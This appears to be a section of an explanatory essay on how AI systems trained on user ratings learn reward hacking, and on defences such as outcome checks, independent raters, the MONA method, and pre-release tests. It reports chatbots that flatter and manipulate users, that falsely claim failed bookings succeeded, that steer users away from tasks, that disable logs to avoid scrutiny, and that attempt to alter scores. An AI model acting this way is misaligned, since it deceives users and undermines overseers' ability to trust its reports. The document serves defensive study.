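Before trusting a rating, a company can wait and check the outcome, which is hard for a system to influence by charming the user. Cursor measures whether its agent's edits remain in the code, and one round of improvements raised this measure by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. A company that runs a booking assistant can check whether the airline has a reservation.

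Users' later opinions are less reliable. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help where the appeal of flattery fades. But people may stay satisfied with a chatbot that has made them dependent on it. At Meta, new users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week. This supports using hearts as a commercial measure, but it is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

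Delayed ratings can also reward manipulation that unfolds over many messages. If the agent learns to maximise a rating that arrives after 20 messages, training can strengthen anything in those messages that raises the rating. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but their training was unstable at that length, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. For dangerous tasks, it seems wiser to use facts that emerge later to cancel undeserved rewards and block a release than to train the agent to maximise ratings that arrive much later.

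### A second rater, and one the system can't reach

A second rater helps if the two make different mistakes. The programmers in Wen's study approved 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. Two such raters judging independently would both approve about 23% of them, but the second adds nothing if the same trick fools both. It is therefore better to give the second rater different information, such as the record of commands that the user never sees.

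Williams and colleagues used another language model as a second judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking, with remarks about the weather at their destination. In the therapy and political settings, the judge detected most of the harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

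A system also has fewer ways to influence its rater if it doesn't know who the rater will be. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages and profile reveal far more. An engineer can have someone outside the conversation score the transcript, while hiding that person's identity from the agent and blocking any message it tries to send them. General tricks can still work, however. They misled Wen's evaluators, who never spoke to the models.

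### Approving one step at a time

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits how far ahead training can reach. An overseer looks at each action and estimates how much it has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Training then increases

$$r^I + r^A$$

for that action alone, where $r^I$ is its immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The learner never adds in rewards from later steps. The overseer looks ahead, and the optimisation does not. In this respect the method resembles COACH.

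Suppose a software agent first decides whether to keep a detailed log and then does a job that a reviewer will rate. The reviewer finds more faults when there is a log.

| First step | Overseer's approval | Reviewer's later rating | Total for a far-sighted learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the log | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Switch it off | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A learner that adds up both scores switches the log off, even though the overseer prefers to keep it. Under *MONA*, the later rating has no effect on the first step, so the learner compares 0.5 with 0.3 and keeps the log. The overseer only had to see switching off the log as slightly worse than keeping it, and didn't need to detect the plan behind it.

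The paper presents this as a tradeoff in which developers reduce reward hacking across several steps but still have to deal with reward hacking within a single step, which should be easier to address. Its title says only that the method "can mitigate" multi-step reward hacking. Single-step reward hacking is a serious problem when the reward comes from users. In the therapy and political experiments of Williams and colleagues, each conversation contained only one reply, and the chatbots still learned to encourage and flatter users, so someone other than the flattered user would have to give the approval.

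This objective has drawbacks. Someone has to judge every step, or a reward model has to do it, with the usual risks. The overseer must also understand why a step is useful. If a first move looks pointless, the agent gets no credit when it later succeeds, so it may miss strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Finally, the length of a step matters. If one step is four hours of unsupervised work, the agent can prepare and carry out a deception before anyone approves anything.

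### Tests for a gap between ratings and outcomes

An engineer can't detect this gap from high ratings, so she needs cases in which she knows what really happened. She can run the following tests on each new version before release.

1. **Compare approval with correctness.** Give raters answers from the versions before and after training, without saying which is which, and have experts establish the truth with no time limit. If approval rises and correctness doesn't, stop. Also measure how many wrong answers the raters approve, using questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. About 70 wrong answers from each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 41% to 65%. A rise half as large needs about 270.
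2. **Plant a failure.** Disconnect the booking tool, or make a file impossible to open, and count how often the system admits it. Then compare the ratings for honest admissions with those for false claims of success. If the false claims score higher, training on those ratings will encourage them.
3. **Change only the user.** Send the same request with different background descriptions, such as an independent person and someone who relies heavily on the chatbot. Look for differences in safety, and take the requests from the training data, since general benchmarks missed the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues found.
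4. **Follow the praised cases.** Choose some highly rated sessions at random and check them a week or a month later. Did the reservation exist? Did the code stay in place, or did someone find a fault in it? Report the failure rate for each version separately.
5. **Count the cases without a rating.** Record how often the system ends a conversation early, asks a question instead of acting, or produces an error that removes the case from the training data. A sudden increase may mean that it has found a way to avoid being scored.
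6. **Search for attempts to reach the scorer.** Put a harmless imitation of the rating database inside a closed test environment and log every attempt to read or change it. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, especially if the system can tell that the database is a fake. A single attempt to change a score is reason enough to halt training until someone has explained it.
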